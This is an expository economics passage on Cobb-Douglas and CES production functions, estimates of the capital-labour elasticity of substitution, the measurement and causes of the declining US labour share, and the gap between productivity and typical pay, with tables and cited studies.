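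Charles Jones, in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (2005), started from ideas. In the simplest version, an idea is a technique in which each hour of work can produce up to a certain amount and each machine up to another amount. Suppose that the number of techniques in which an hour can produce more than x falls in proportion to x^(−λ), and the number in which a machine can produce more than x falls in proportion to x^(−μ), and that the two are independent. The number of techniques that can turn K machines and L hours into output y is then proportional to K^μ L^λ ÷ y^(λ+μ). Firms use the best technique, which is roughly where this number has fallen to one. Solving for y gives

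y proportional to K^(μ/(λ+μ)) × L^(λ/(λ+μ))

This is Cobb-Douglas, and if λ is twice μ, labour receives two thirds of output.

Drozd, Taschereau-Dumouchel and Tavares (2022), in *Understanding Growth Through Automation*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, derive the same function from automation. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and more complex tasks need more capital to automate. Firms automate every task for which capital is cheaper than labour. When the number of tasks that need more than x units of capital is proportional to x^(−1/3), a doubling of wages relative to the cost of capital leads firms to automate 21 per cent of the tasks people still do. The wage bill per unit of output rises 59 per cent, because hourly pay has doubled and hours have fallen by a fifth. The capital bill per unit of output also rises 59 per cent, because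 the newly automated tasks need more capital, so labour's share of output stays at two thirds.

Automation does not have to lower the labour share, but this depends on machines improving across all tasks together. Drozd and colleagues suggest that information technology has not worked that way. When progress is concentrated in the tasks firms are about to automate, the labour share falls.

These models show that a Cobb-Douglas economy is possible, but not that any actual economy is Cobb-Douglas. All three depend on a power law, and a different distribution would give a different production function, in which the labour share changes as capital accumulates.

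### A sharper test

Cobb-Douglas differs from its rivals in the elasticity of substitution, σ, which affects what happens to wages when capital per worker grows and technology does not. This elasticity measures how far firms change the mix of capital and labour when their relative price changes. Suppose bakers' pay rises 10 per cent relative to the cost of ovens. If σ is 1, as in Cobb-Douglas, bakeries raise the number of ovens per hour of work by about 10 per cent, and labour's share of income does not change. If σ is 0.5, the increase is only about 5 per cent and labour's share rises. If σ is 1.5, it is about 15 per cent and labour's share falls.

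The constant-elasticity production function allows σ to take any positive value:

Y = [a(A_K K)^ρ + (1−a)(A_L L)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here a is a constant between zero and one, A_K is technology that makes capital more effective, and A_L is labour-augmenting technology. As σ approaches 1 the function turns into Cobb-Douglas. Differentiating with respect to L gives

∂Y/∂L = (1−a) A_L^ρ L^(ρ−1) × [a(A_K K)^ρ + (1−a)(A_L L)^ρ]^(1/ρ − 1)

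The expression in square brackets equals Y^ρ, so the last factor is Y^(1−ρ). The marginal product is therefore (1−a) A_L^ρ (Y/L)^(1−ρ), and 1−ρ equals 1/σ. If employers pay the marginal product, then

w = (1−a) A_L^ρ (Y/L)^(1/σ)

If A_L is unchanged, a 1 per cent rise in output per worker raises the wage by 1/σ per cent. The table shows the effect of a 20 per cent rise in output per worker, caused by capital deepening alone, in an economy where labour initially receives 60 per cent of output.

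| σ | Extra capital per worker needed | Wage | Labour share | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +71% | +44% | 72% | −51% |
| 1 | +58% | +20% | 60% | −24% |
| 1.5 | +55% | +13% | 56% | −16% |

Output per worker rises equally in all three rows, but wages rise more than three times as much in the first row as in the last.

Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow (1961) introduced this function to a wide audience in *Capital-Labor Substitution and Economic Efficiency* and estimated the wage relation by comparing output per worker with wages in 24 manufacturing industries across 19 countries. If technology is the same everywhere, a country with 1 per cent higher wages should have σ per cent higher output per worker. Their estimates of σ ranged from 0.72 to 1.01, and all but one were below 1. They got 0.57 from American data for 1909 to 1949.

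Output per worker is by definition the wage divided by the labour share, so if the share is the same in rich and poor countries, the estimate of σ has to be 1 whatever the technology. An estimate below 1 means only that labour receives a larger share where wages are higher. An economist can draw conclusions about technology from the estimate only by assuming that wages differ between countries for some reason other than A_L.

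Estimating σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, by comparing wages and output per worker across countries relies on the doubtful assumption that workers in high-wage countries are no more effective than workers elsewhere. If they are more effective, because of better schooling or methods, the estimate is biased towards 1, the Cobb-Douglas value, whether the true σ is above or below 1. Such comparisons therefore support Cobb-Douglas less strongly than they appear to.

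### What the estimates show

Most later estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1, the value Cobb-Douglas assumes. In *σ: The Long and Short of It* (2008), Robert Chirinko found widely scattered estimates but judged that the weight of the evidence pointed to a value between 0.4 and 0.6. Knoblach, Rößler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. They put the long-run figure for the whole American economy between 0.45 and 0.87, and rejected Cobb-Douglas.

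Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies in many countries. The average was 0.9, close enough to 1 to make Cobb-Douglas look like a fair approximation, but they found signs of publication bias. A negative σ makes no economic sense, so researchers who get one tend to look for a mistake or try another method. An estimate that is too high by the same amount looks plausible and gets published. Imprecise studies, which produce the most extreme results, therefore push the published average up.

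Gechert and colleagues corrected for this by examining how the estimates change with their precision. They also gave preference to data on industries or firms over comparisons between countries, and to studies that use information on the cost of capital as well as on wages. The average fell to 0.3, and correcting for publication bias accounted for at least half of the drop.

An elasticity of substitution of 0.3 is probably too low for a whole economy. A single firm may find it hard to replace workers with machines, but when wages rise, customers also move from firms that use a lot of labour to firms that use little, which increases substitution across the economy. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, measured both effects for American manufacturing. They used differences in local wages to estimate how factories in high-wage areas adjust, then added the movement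 of business between factories, and found an elasticity between 0.5 and 0.7 for the whole sector.

Some studies of whole economies find that σ is above 1. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, estimated it at about 1.25 by comparing countries' trends in the labour share with trends in the price of investment goods. The World Economic Forum (2016) noted that several economy-wide studies put σ above 1, while most studies of firms put it below 1. The movement of business between firms explains part of this gap, but in Oberfield and Raval's figures it does not raise σ above 1.

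| Estimate | Evidence | σ | Wage gain if capital deepening adds 20% to output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow and colleagues | US, 1909–49 | 0.57 | 38% |
| Chirinko | Survey of studies | 0.4–0.6 | 36–58% |
| Knoblach and colleagues | 77 studies of the US | 0.45–0.87 | 23–50% |
| Gechert and colleagues, raw average | 121 studies | 0.9 | 22% |
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected | Same studies | 0.3 | 84% |
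| Oberfield and Raval | US factories | 0.5–0.7 | 30–44% |
| Karabarbounis and Neiman | Trends across countries | 1.25 | 16% |

The 84 per cent would take labour's share from 60 to 92 per cent of output. No rich country has had such a rise, although capital per worker has grown greatly. If σ is well below 1, something else must have held the labour share down, and the obvious candidate is technology.

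### Why σ and technology are hard to separate

Suppose that over 25 years output per hour rises 50 per cent, capital per hour rises 40 per cent, and the labour share falls from 60 to 57 per cent. If σ is 1.5, technology made labour 29 per cent more effective and capital 33 per cent more effective, so progress was nearly even. If σ is 0.5, labour became 58 per cent more effective and capital did not improve. Both explanations fit the output, the wage and the return on capital exactly. No statistical method can distinguish between them from these data alone, because national accounts do not record A_K and A_L, and economists infer them from the same figures that they use to estimate σ.

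Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez set out this problem formally in 1978. To get around it, researchers have to restrict how technology changes, and the restriction affects their estimate of σ. Pol Antràs, in *Is the U.S. Aggregate Production Function Cobb-Douglas?* (2004), used American data for 1948 to 1998. Assuming that technology improves capital and labour equally, Antràs estimated a σ not significantly different from 1. This assumption pushes the estimate towards 1 when the labour share is steady, because under it the share can stay steady while capital per worker grows only if σ is 1. When Antràs let technology improve capital and labour at different steady rates, the estimate was significantly lower.

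Economy-wide estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, need an assumption about technology that nobody can check. Studies that compare places with the same technology but different wages, as Oberfield and Raval do with factories, avoid most of this problem, but they cover only manufacturing, which is now a small part of employment in rich countries. The evidence for a σ below 1 is strong, though it is better for factories than for offices, hospitals or shops.

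### What the range means for premise 2

Premise 2 was that marginal product is a fixed fraction of output per worker. In growth rates, the wage formula becomes

wage growth = (1/σ) × growth in output per hour + (1 − 1/σ) × growth in A_L

The fraction stays fixed if σ is 1, as in Cobb-Douglas, or if A_L grows exactly as fast as output per hour, as on a balanced growth path. If σ is 0.5, wage growth in the formula is twice the growth in output per hour minus the growth in A_L. If output per hour grows 2 per cent a year, wages grow 2.5 per cent when A_L grows 1.5 per cent, and 1.5 per cent when A_L grows 2.5 per cent. Over 25 years, with the same productivity growth, wages rise 85 per cent on the first path and 45 per cent on the second.

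When σ is below 1, wages grow faster than output per worker if growth comes from extra capital, but more slowly if labour-augmenting technology grows faster than capital. Suppose A_L rises 20 per cent while capital stays the same, again with a starting labour share of 60 per cent. If σ is 0.5, output per worker rises 11 per cent but the wage rises only 3 per cent, because capital is now scarce relative to effective labour. If σ is 0.3, the wage falls. The wage catches up with output per worker once capital has also grown by 20 per cent, as on a balanced growth path.

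In the United States, output per hour rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while hourly pay measured against output prices rose only about 0.4 per cent. For the formula to fit these figures, labour-augmenting technology must have improved by 3.8 per cent if σ is 0.5, or worsened by 3 per cent if σ is 1.5. Both results are hard to believe. The formula assumes that employers always pay the marginal product, so rising profit margins may explain much of the gap between pay and productivity.

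For AI, the important elasticity is the one between labour and AI systems, and there is little historical data on it. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, treats AI as a separate kind of capital and finds that better AI raises wages unless σ passes a threshold far above standard estimates, beyond which wages fall. Those estimates come mostly from buildings, vehicles and machines that still need people to work with them. An AI system that can do a whole job by itself might have a much higher σ.

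## The labour share: how it is measured and why it has fallen

Premise 3 requires the labour share to stay constant, and for half a century after the Second World War the American share came close. It fluctuated but kept returning to between 60 and 66 per cent of output. In 1939 John Maynard Keynes called the stability of the British and American shares "a bit of a miracle" (Karabarbounis 2023, *Perspectives on the Labor Share*), but by 1958 Solow was warning that this stability might be an optical illusion. Since 2000 the American share has dropped by about 11 percentage points.

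### The American record

The labour share in the BLS series for nonfarm business peaked at 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960, according to Phillips's Axios article *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). It was still about 64 per cent at the start of 2000, but averaged 56.5 per cent in 2017 and fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

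Few economists noticed the fall in the labour share when it began, because the share had dipped and recovered before. *Declining Labor Share* (2024), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, describes how its writer decided to wait a few years after the drops of the early 1980s and early 1990s. The share recovered both times, but it did not recover after the drop of the early 2000s.

The fall in the labour share looks larger when measured from 2000, because the share had just risen. Historical figures that BLS published in 2017 show it climbing from 60.4 per cent in mid-1997 to 63.9 per cent in early 2000, during the computer boom. The fall to 53 per cent is about 11 points from the early 2000 level, but about 7 points from the mid-1997 level.

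Comparing figures from before and after a revision can also mislead. BLS first put the share for the second quarter of 2026 at 52.9 per cent, as GDN Online reported, and then at 52.8 per cent, the figure most headlines used. The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr still used 52.8 in a speech published on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), although BLS had by then revised its figures from 2021 onwards to match new national accounts. The current index, in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), gives about 54.0 per cent for the first quarter and 53.4 for the second. The share therefore fell again in the third quarter, to 53.0 per cent, although comparing it with the old 52.8 suggests a small rise.

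### What the fall means for pay

By the accounting identity, hourly pay equals the labour share times output per hour, adjusted for relative prices. If output per hour and relative prices were unaffected, a fall in the share from 64 to 53 per cent would leave hourly pay about 17 per cent lower than a constant share would have (53 ÷ 64 is 0.83). Over 26 years, that lowers pay growth by 0.7 percentage points a year. By comparison, output per hour grew by 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019.

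A fall in the labour share from 64 to 53 per cent lowers pay by 17 per cent if output per hour stays the same, but whatever lowered the share may also have changed output per hour. If firms adopted machines that caused this fall and raised output per hour by 30 per cent, pay would be 8 per cent higher than without the machines. Output per hour would have to rise by 21 per cent to leave pay unchanged. If higher markups caused the same fall in the share, firms would also buy fewer machines, so output per hour would fall and workers would lose more than 17 per cent.

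The 17 per cent is the gap that opens between pay and productivity. It equals the loss to workers only if productivity would have been the same without the fall in the labour share.

### How much of the fall is measurement

Wages and benefits of employees are easy to classify as labour income. Everything else requires a decision, beginning with people who work for themselves.

A self-employed plumber's income combines pay for work with a return on capital, such as a van. BLS assumes that the plumber's time is worth the average hourly pay of employees and counts the rest as capital income. Suppose the plumber works 2,000 hours and makes $80,000 when employees average $32 an hour. BLS counts $64,000 as pay and $16,000, a fifth of the total, as capital income. If the plumber later does the same work with the same van but makes $160,000, while average pay has risen to $40 an hour, BLS counts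 half of the plumber's income as capital income.

*Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, a Tax Foundation analysis by DiSalvo and York, estimates that across the economy the portion of self-employment income that BLS treats as capital income also rose, from less than a fifth in 1990 to about half today. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin concluded in 2013 that BLS's treatment of this income accounted for a third of the fall in the headline labour share. After correcting for it, they still found a drop of a little over 4 percentage points between 1948–87 and 2010–12, according to Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share*.

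Karabarbounis prefers to assume that the self-employed have the same labour share as everybody else, since there is no obvious reason why technology should change when a business incorporates. The table shows the fall in the American labour share under this assumption, the BLS assumption, and four other definitions. All rows except the last give trend estimates for the whole economy.

| Definition of the US labour share | Fall 1946–2022, points | Fall per decade 1996–2022, points |
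|---|---|---|
| Self-employed earn employees' hourly pay (closest to BLS) | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| Self-employed have the same labour share as others | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| The same, without housing | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| The same, without government | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| The same, with a return on government's capital | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Corporations only | 7.2 | 3.3 |

The choice of definition can halve the measured postwar fall in the labour share, but it matters less for the period since 1996, when the share fell by at least 1.8 percentage points a decade on every definition.

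Even the corporate labour share, which seems the safest measure because corporations record wages and profits separately, depends partly on how owners choose to label their income. Since a tax reform in 1986, many American firms have organised as pass-through businesses, whose profits the government taxes only on the owner's personal return. An owner-manager can then save tax by taking a smaller salary and a larger profit. In *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2019) compared the actual labour share with what it would have been if businesses had kept their pre-reform legal forms. They found that the shift to pass-throughs explains 30 per cent of the fall in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017, and that half of that is pay relabelled as profit.

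Housing lowers the measured labour share because national accounts count the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves as output, but almost none of it as labour income. Matthew Rognlie argued in 2015 that this income is hard to measure and goes mostly to workers, who own the houses. Leaving housing out takes 2 percentage points off the postwar fall in Karabarbounis's preferred economy-wide measure. Housing cannot explain any of the fall in the BLS series, which already excludes owner-occupied homes.

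The remaining disputes are about what to count as output. Part of each year's output only replaces worn-out buildings, equipment and software, and nobody can spend it. DiSalvo and York put this depreciation at nearly 17 cents of every dollar of American income in the second quarter of 2026. Depreciation has grown as firms have bought more computers and software, which wear out faster than buildings. If depreciation rises from 12 to 17 per cent of output while labour's share of the rest stays at 70 per cent, labour's share of total output falls from 61.6 to 58.1 per cent.

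Several economists therefore measure the share after depreciation, and some find no long-run fall. *Actually, the Labor Share Has Not Been Declining* (2024), from CEPR, a left-leaning Washington think tank, put labour's share of corporate output after depreciation at 67.7 per cent in 1947 and 67.8 per cent in 2023. DiSalvo and York look at all private income and also subtract taxes on production and on corporate profits. They find that employees' pay was about 69 per cent of the remaining income in the late 1940s, about 75 per cent in the 1970s and 68.3 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

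This comparison with the 1940s depends on leaving self-employment income out of the labour share. That income was about 18 per cent of the total in the late 1940s, when there were many more farmers, and is 9.1 per cent now. DiSalvo and York themselves think most of it is payment for work. If three quarters of it is, labour received 82.5 per cent of all income in the late 1940s, a little over 80 per cent in the 1970s and 75 per cent in 2026. Over the same period, income that clearly belongs to capital rose from 13 to 22.6 per cent. On these figures the labour share has fallen, but the fall began later and is smaller than in the BLS series.

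Software and other intellectual property raise a similar question. American statisticians used to treat software as a cost, like flour, and now treat it as investment, which is part of output. Suppose a bakery chain has $100 left after paying for ingredients, and always pays its staff 64 per cent of what remains after it has also paid for software. Its staff receive about $62.70 when it spends $2 on software and $57.60 when it spends $10. The labour share is 64 per cent in both cases under the old rule, but falls from 62.7 to 57.6 per cent under the new one.

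In 2020, Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng recalculated the American labour share under the old rule. Grossman and Oberfield (2022) report in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* that the recalculated share was still rather low, but well within the range of the past century. Karabarbounis thinks the new rule is right because software earns future returns for its owners.

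Subtracting depreciation or software from output lowers measured output per hour and raises the labour share by the same factor, leaving pay unchanged. Some of what looked like a falling labour share then appears as slower productivity growth. An economist who believes that the share is constant after depreciation therefore has to forecast pay from output per hour after depreciation, rather than from the headline figure that BLS publishes every quarter, which has been growing faster.

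### Other countries

The labour share has fallen in most countries, though usually by less than in the United States in recent decades. Karabarbounis used national accounts for 57 countries that produce 85 per cent of world output, and found that the median country's labour share fell by 2.5 percentage points between 1995 and 2019. The comparable American measure fell by about 4 points over a period of that length. The share rose in at least a quarter of the countries. In the 27 countries with data from 1980, the median fall between 1980 and 2019 was 6.7 points.

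Among the 16 largest economies, the labour share has risen over the long run in Brazil, Britain and Russia and fallen in the other 13, including China, India, Germany, France and Japan. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton have questioned such comparisons because some countries include housing in their corporate accounts and others do not.

Del Río and Rebelo, in *OECD labour share trends*, studied 29 mostly rich countries and found that in many of them the share has stabilised or recovered since about 2008. A fall that starts and stops at different times in different countries is hard to reconcile with a single cause. Karabarbounis, however, thinks it unlikely that the share fell for unrelated reasons in economies as different as India and the United States.

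### Three terms that can move the share

A firm with market power pays its workers their marginal product divided by its markup of price over cost and multiplied by the markdown, the fraction of an hour's worth to the firm that the worker receives. The markdown is 1 if employers compete fully for staff. Multiplying by hours and dividing by output gives

labour share = output elasticity of labour × markdown ÷ markup

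The output elasticity of labour is the percentage by which output rises when hours rise by 1 per cent. Under Cobb-Douglas it is the constant 1−α.

Each explanation of the falling share involves a change in at least one of these terms. The invented figures below show how much each term would have to change.

| | Output elasticity | Markdown | Markup | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 64% |
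| Technology alone | 0.61 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 53% |
| Employers' power alone | 0.74 | 0.79 | 1.10 | 53% |
| Markups alone | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.33 | 53% |
| Some of each | 0.70 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 53% |

Any one cause has to be large to account for the whole fall, whereas modest changes in all three terms are enough together.

The causes in the table affect pay differently. When only the markup or the markdown changes, an hour of work with the same equipment produces as much as before, but the worker gets less of it. Firms adopt a new technique because it lowers costs, which normally means more output per hour, so pay may rise even as the labour share falls.

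### Technology and cheaper capital

The price of machines and software has fallen for decades relative to the price of consumer goods. Whether this lowers the labour share depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. In 2014, Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated σ at 1.25 and attributed about half of the fall in the world's labour share to the roughly 25 per cent fall in the relative price of investment goods.

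Karabarbounis's formula shows how much cheaper capital changes the labour share. In a competitive economy, a 25 per cent fall in the cost of capital lowers the share from 64 to 61.3 per cent if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 1.25. That is about half of the roughly 5-point fall in the global labour share since 1975. If σ is 0.6, which is closer to most estimates, the same fall in the cost of capital raises the labour share to 67.9 per cent.

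Grossman and Oberfield have other doubts. Investment goods were also getting cheaper from the 1950s to the 1970s, if more slowly, but the labour share was stable. When Andrew Glover and Jacob Short changed which data they included, or allowed for changes in interest rates, the relationship between the price of investment goods and the labour share disappeared.

If σ is below 1, technology can still lower the share by making labour more effective faster than capital grows. Del Río and Rebelo conclude that this happened in most of their 29 countries. Technical change lowered the labour share by an average of 0.33 per cent a year, while capital deepening raised it by 0.28 per cent a year. This accounts for much of the movement in the share in the United States, Britain and Australia without any change in market power.

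Their estimates also imply that capital has become less effective in nearly every country, and at an accelerating rate. That is hard to reconcile with decades of better computers, and it may partly reflect mistakes in measuring capital. Karabarbounis, who favours a technological explanation, calls such explanations "the most irrefutable", because a falling labour share fits both better capital with σ above 1 and worse capital with σ below 1.

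Emin Dinlersoz and Zoltan Wolf used a 1991 survey of American factories and found that the more automated ones had lower labour shares, and that those that had invested more in automation saw larger falls over the next five to ten years. Grossman and Oberfield explain why such comparisons between factories do not settle what happens to a whole economy. Suppose σ is 0.5 and one bakery finds a method that makes each hour of its staff's work 20 per cent more effective. It still pays the going wage, so its labour share falls from 60 to about 58 per cent, and a researcher comparing bakeries would attribute the fall to the new method. But if every firm finds such a method, the wage rises by 20 per cent once capital has caught up, and the share returns to 60 per cent.

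### Large firms and profits

The aggregate labour share is an average of firms' labour shares, weighted by their output, so it can fall even if no firm's share changes. If small bakeries pay 70 per cent of their output to workers and a large chain pays 50 per cent, the average falls from 62 to 58 per cent when the chain grows from 40 to 60 per cent of total output.

David Autor and colleagues (2020) argued that such a shift to "superstar" firms explains much of the fall. New technology helped the most productive firms to expand, and these firms have low labour shares because they earn more on each sale and spread their fixed staff costs over more output. Industries that became more concentrated also had faster growth in total factor productivity and patents, which one would not expect if the leading firms had merely stopped competing. The argument also fits Karabarbounis's finding that the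 American fall happened almost entirely within industries, rather than through a shift towards industries with low labour shares.

Danial Lashkari and colleagues found that cheaper computing helped large French firms gain market share between 1995 and 2007, which pushed down the national labour share. But it also raised the labour share within firms. In their model the two effects cancelled out, so cheaper computing did not reduce the national labour share.

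If large firms use their position to raise prices, the markup changes as well. Simcha Barkai (2020) tested this by estimating what firms' capital should have cost them, given interest rates. Labour's share of output and the estimated capital share had both fallen since the 1980s, whereas capital's share should have risen if machines had simply replaced workers. Barkai interpreted the growing remainder as pure profit.

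The result depends heavily on the interest rate. When a country's capital is worth about three years of output, an error of 1 percentage point in the required return changes capital's estimated share by 3 points, nearly half the fall in the labour share that Barkai set out to explain. Karabarbounis and Neiman later examined the same remainder and thought that errors in measuring the return were the most likely explanation, though no explanation fully satisfied them. Estimates of markups also disagree about timing. Jan De Loecker and colleagues find that markups have risen since the early 1980s, and faster since the 2008 financial crisis. Del Río and Rebelo measure the whole gap between wages and marginal products and find that in the United States it narrowed in the 1980s and again from about 2012.

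Evidence since the pandemic favours higher profits as the explanation for the fall in the labour share. Phillips quotes the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who found that the return on capital in American corporations outside finance rose after the pandemic and has stayed higher. Cheaper or more plentiful capital would have pushed the return down. Either a higher markup or technology that makes existing capital more productive would raise it.

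### Offshoring and bargaining power

Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin proposed a different cause for the fall that remained after they corrected for self-employment. They suggested that American firms had moved the labour-intensive parts of their production abroad, so the remaining domestic production used more capital per hour of work, which lowered the output elasticity of labour. The labour share fell most in the industries whose exposure to imports grew most, and this relationship was strong enough to account for 3.3 of the 3.9 percentage points by which the payroll share had fallen over 25 years.

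Their figure comes from a comparison between industries, so it has the same limitation as the comparisons between bakeries. Offshoring also does not easily explain why the labour share fell in China, India, Mexico and Thailand, where much of the work went. Within the United States, Karabarbounis found that the labour share fell in 16 of 20 industries between the periods 1987–2003 and 2005–2021. It fell by 11.6 points in manufacturing and 14.3 in wholesale trade, but it also fell by 5.1 in health care and 6.4 in education, even though few hospitals or schools can move abroad.

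Weaker bargaining power lowers the labour share through the markdown. A strong union can win its members part of a firm's profit, which raises the markdown, potentially above 1. As unions shrink, employers keep more of the profit. Stansbury and Summers made this case in 2020, pointing out that the extra pay workers got in unions, large firms and high-wage industries had shrunk. There is also suggestive evidence from Germany, France and Italy, where Del Río and Rebelo find that changes in the gap between wages and marginal products account for much of the movement in the labour share, although that gap reflects taxes and markups as well as bargaining.

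Union decline does not easily explain the timing of the fall in the US labour share. Union membership had been shrinking as a share of the workforce since the 1950s, but the labour share held up for most of that time. Elsby and colleagues looked for a link between the two declines across industries and found the evidence inconclusive.

Grossman and Oberfield counted more than 12,000 books, articles and papers published on the subject over ten years and concluded that together they explain the fall "many times over". They suggest several reasons. Many studies describe different aspects of the same underlying change, as when one credits computers and another the large firms that use them best. Comparisons between firms or regions leave out changes in wages that affect everybody. Journals may also prefer studies of forces that lower the share, so forces that raise it get little attention. The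 published effects therefore can't be added up to find the total, and the figures above are better read as upper limits for each cause.

### Whether AI has contributed

About two thirds of the fall in the American labour share since 2000 had happened by 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI cannot have caused that part. DiSalvo and York also note that the largest jump in capital's share came in 2020 and 2021.

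Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to the recent fall in the US labour share. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) suggested in May that AI was beginning to make workers more productive while possibly steering the returns towards investors and business owners. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks that the productivity gains behind the share's record low largely came before AI. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, slower hiring and capital spending, and says that AI has so far mainly added to the concentration of business in a few firms (Roytburg, 2026).

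Higher oil prices probably also explain some of the recent fall. The share was slightly higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in the third quarter of 2025, so all of the past year's fall came in the second and third quarters of 2026. In the second quarter, output prices rose at an annual rate of 7.0 per cent while unit labour costs rose at 1.9 per cent, and this gap alone lowered the share from 54.0 to 53.4 per cent. Roytburg describes a spring and summer of inflation driven by oil. Oil producers pay only about a third of their output to labour, so a rise in oil prices lowers the national share temporarily, without any change in technology. Any part of the fall caused by oil should reverse when oil prices do.

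Investment in AI could also lower the labour share before AI replaces any workers. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that spending on data centres is crowding out housing construction and factories, and that data centres employ very few people for the capital they use. Krugman expects this to slow wage growth and thinks real wages could conceivably fall, though mass unemployment is unlikely. Under Cobb-Douglas, less investment in factories lowers output per worker and wages by the same proportion, so the labour share falls only to the extent that output shifts towards industries that use little labour.

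AI servers become obsolete within a few years, so as firms buy more of them, depreciation takes up a larger part of output. The headline labour share could then fall even if labour kept the same fraction of output after depreciation. Barr said that changes in how statisticians assign income explain part of the long fall, but that a downward trend remains after adjustments and has been particularly steep over the past year.

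Grossman and Oberfield argued in 2022 that the labour share was unlikely to keep falling, because economic forces stabilise it. For instance, when machines raise the wage premium for skilled work, more people train for it, and when labour becomes cheaper, inventors have less reason to develop labour-saving technology. Such adjustments take years, and the share has fallen since they wrote. Daco thinks it could fall below 50 per cent as long as the gains go mainly to capital and a limited number of firms.

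## Average pay and typical pay in the data

The labour share is based on total pay, so it can hold steady while most workers' pay falls behind the average. Premise 4, that average pay represents typical pay, therefore needs a separate test, which usually compares output per hour with the pay of workers near the middle of the distribution.

The best-known comparison is the productivity–pay series that EPI updated in July 2026. It compares net output per hour in the whole American economy with the hourly pay, including benefits, of production and nonsupervisory workers, a group that excludes managers and executives and makes up about 80 per cent of private-sector employees. From the end of 1979 to the first quarter of 2026, net output per hour rose 93 per cent and these workers' pay rose 34 per cent. If their pay had kept up, it would now be about 45 per cent higher.

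The gap between pay and productivity grew fastest at first. From the end of 1979 to the end of 1996, these workers' hourly pay fell slightly while net output per hour grew by 19 per cent. Since then, their pay has risen 36 per cent and productivity 62 per cent.

Measured pay growth in recent years depends on the starting date. Pay jumped 5 per cent in the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic put many low-paid people out of work and so raised the average among those who kept their jobs. It then fell for two years. By early 2026, productivity was 12 per cent higher than at the end of 2019 and pay was 6 per cent higher, but pay had hardly grown from its pandemic peak.

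Data revisions also change the estimates. EPI's *Growing inequalities, reflecting growing employer power, have generated a productivity–pay gap*, which used an earlier version of the data, put growth from 1979 to 2019 at 60 per cent for productivity and 14 per cent for pay. The current series gives 69 and 24 per cent for the same years. The gap is almost unchanged, but the growth in typical pay is less certain than a single chart suggests.

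Economists also use the pay of the median worker, who earns more than half of all workers and less than the other half. Stansbury and Summers prefer the median because a change at the top or bottom of the nonsupervisory group can move its average, and some service firms seem to report only their hourly-paid staff. In 2015 the median worker received $22.04 an hour and the average nonsupervisory worker $26.61. From 1973 to 2016 both figures rose 11 or 12 per cent after inflation, while net output per hour rose 75 per cent.

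### What the gap consists of

The gap between output per hour and median pay has several parts. EPI has separated them twice, in *Growing inequalities* and in the earlier *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker’s Pay*. The table starts from gross output per hour and removes one part of the gap at a time.

| Per cent a year, United States | 1973–2014 | 1979–2019 |
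|---|---|---|
| Gross output per hour | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Output that replaces worn-out capital | −0.19 | −0.20 |
| Fall in the labour share | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Consumer prices rising faster than output prices | −0.33 | −0.19 |
| Average pay rising faster than median pay | −0.66 | −0.61 |
| Median hourly pay, with benefits | 0.20 | 0.38 |

(The columns add up to within 0.01, because of rounding.)

Only the fifth row tests premise 4, and it accounts for about half of the gap in both periods. Average pay grew 0.61 percentage points a year faster than median pay, so by 2019 median pay was 22 per cent lower relative to the average than in 1979. Most of the difference went to the highest earners. EPI reports that wages grew 26 per cent for the lowest-paid 90 per cent of workers from 1979 to 2019, and 160 per cent for the top 1 per cent.

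The pay figures include benefits, which narrows the gap. The median wage alone grew 0.09 per cent a year from 1973 to 2014, less than half as fast as median pay with benefits. But nobody records the median worker's benefits directly, so EPI multiplies the median wage by the national ratio of total pay to wages. If better-paid workers receive more generous benefits relative to their wages, this overstates the median worker's pay.

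The price row is the least certain. Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers (2021), in *Productivity and Pay in the United States and Canada*, found that average American pay from 1961 to 2019 kept pace with net output per hour when deflated by the price index for personal consumption expenditures, but grew 41 percentage points less when deflated by the consumer price index. Neither EPI nor its critics have a settled explanation for the gap between consumer and output prices, and EPI says it is agnostic about whether the gap is a technical matter.

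The sizes of the parts have changed over time, as EPI's figures for shorter periods show.

| Per cent a year, United States | 1979–1995 | 1995–2000 | 2000–2007 | 2007–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net output per hour | 1.19 | 2.13 | 1.94 | 0.94 |
| Prices | −0.24 | −0.48 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Labour share | −0.14 | +0.53 | −0.65 | −0.27 |
| Average over median | −0.74 | −1.09 | −0.54 | −0.29 |
| Median hourly pay | 0.07 | 1.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

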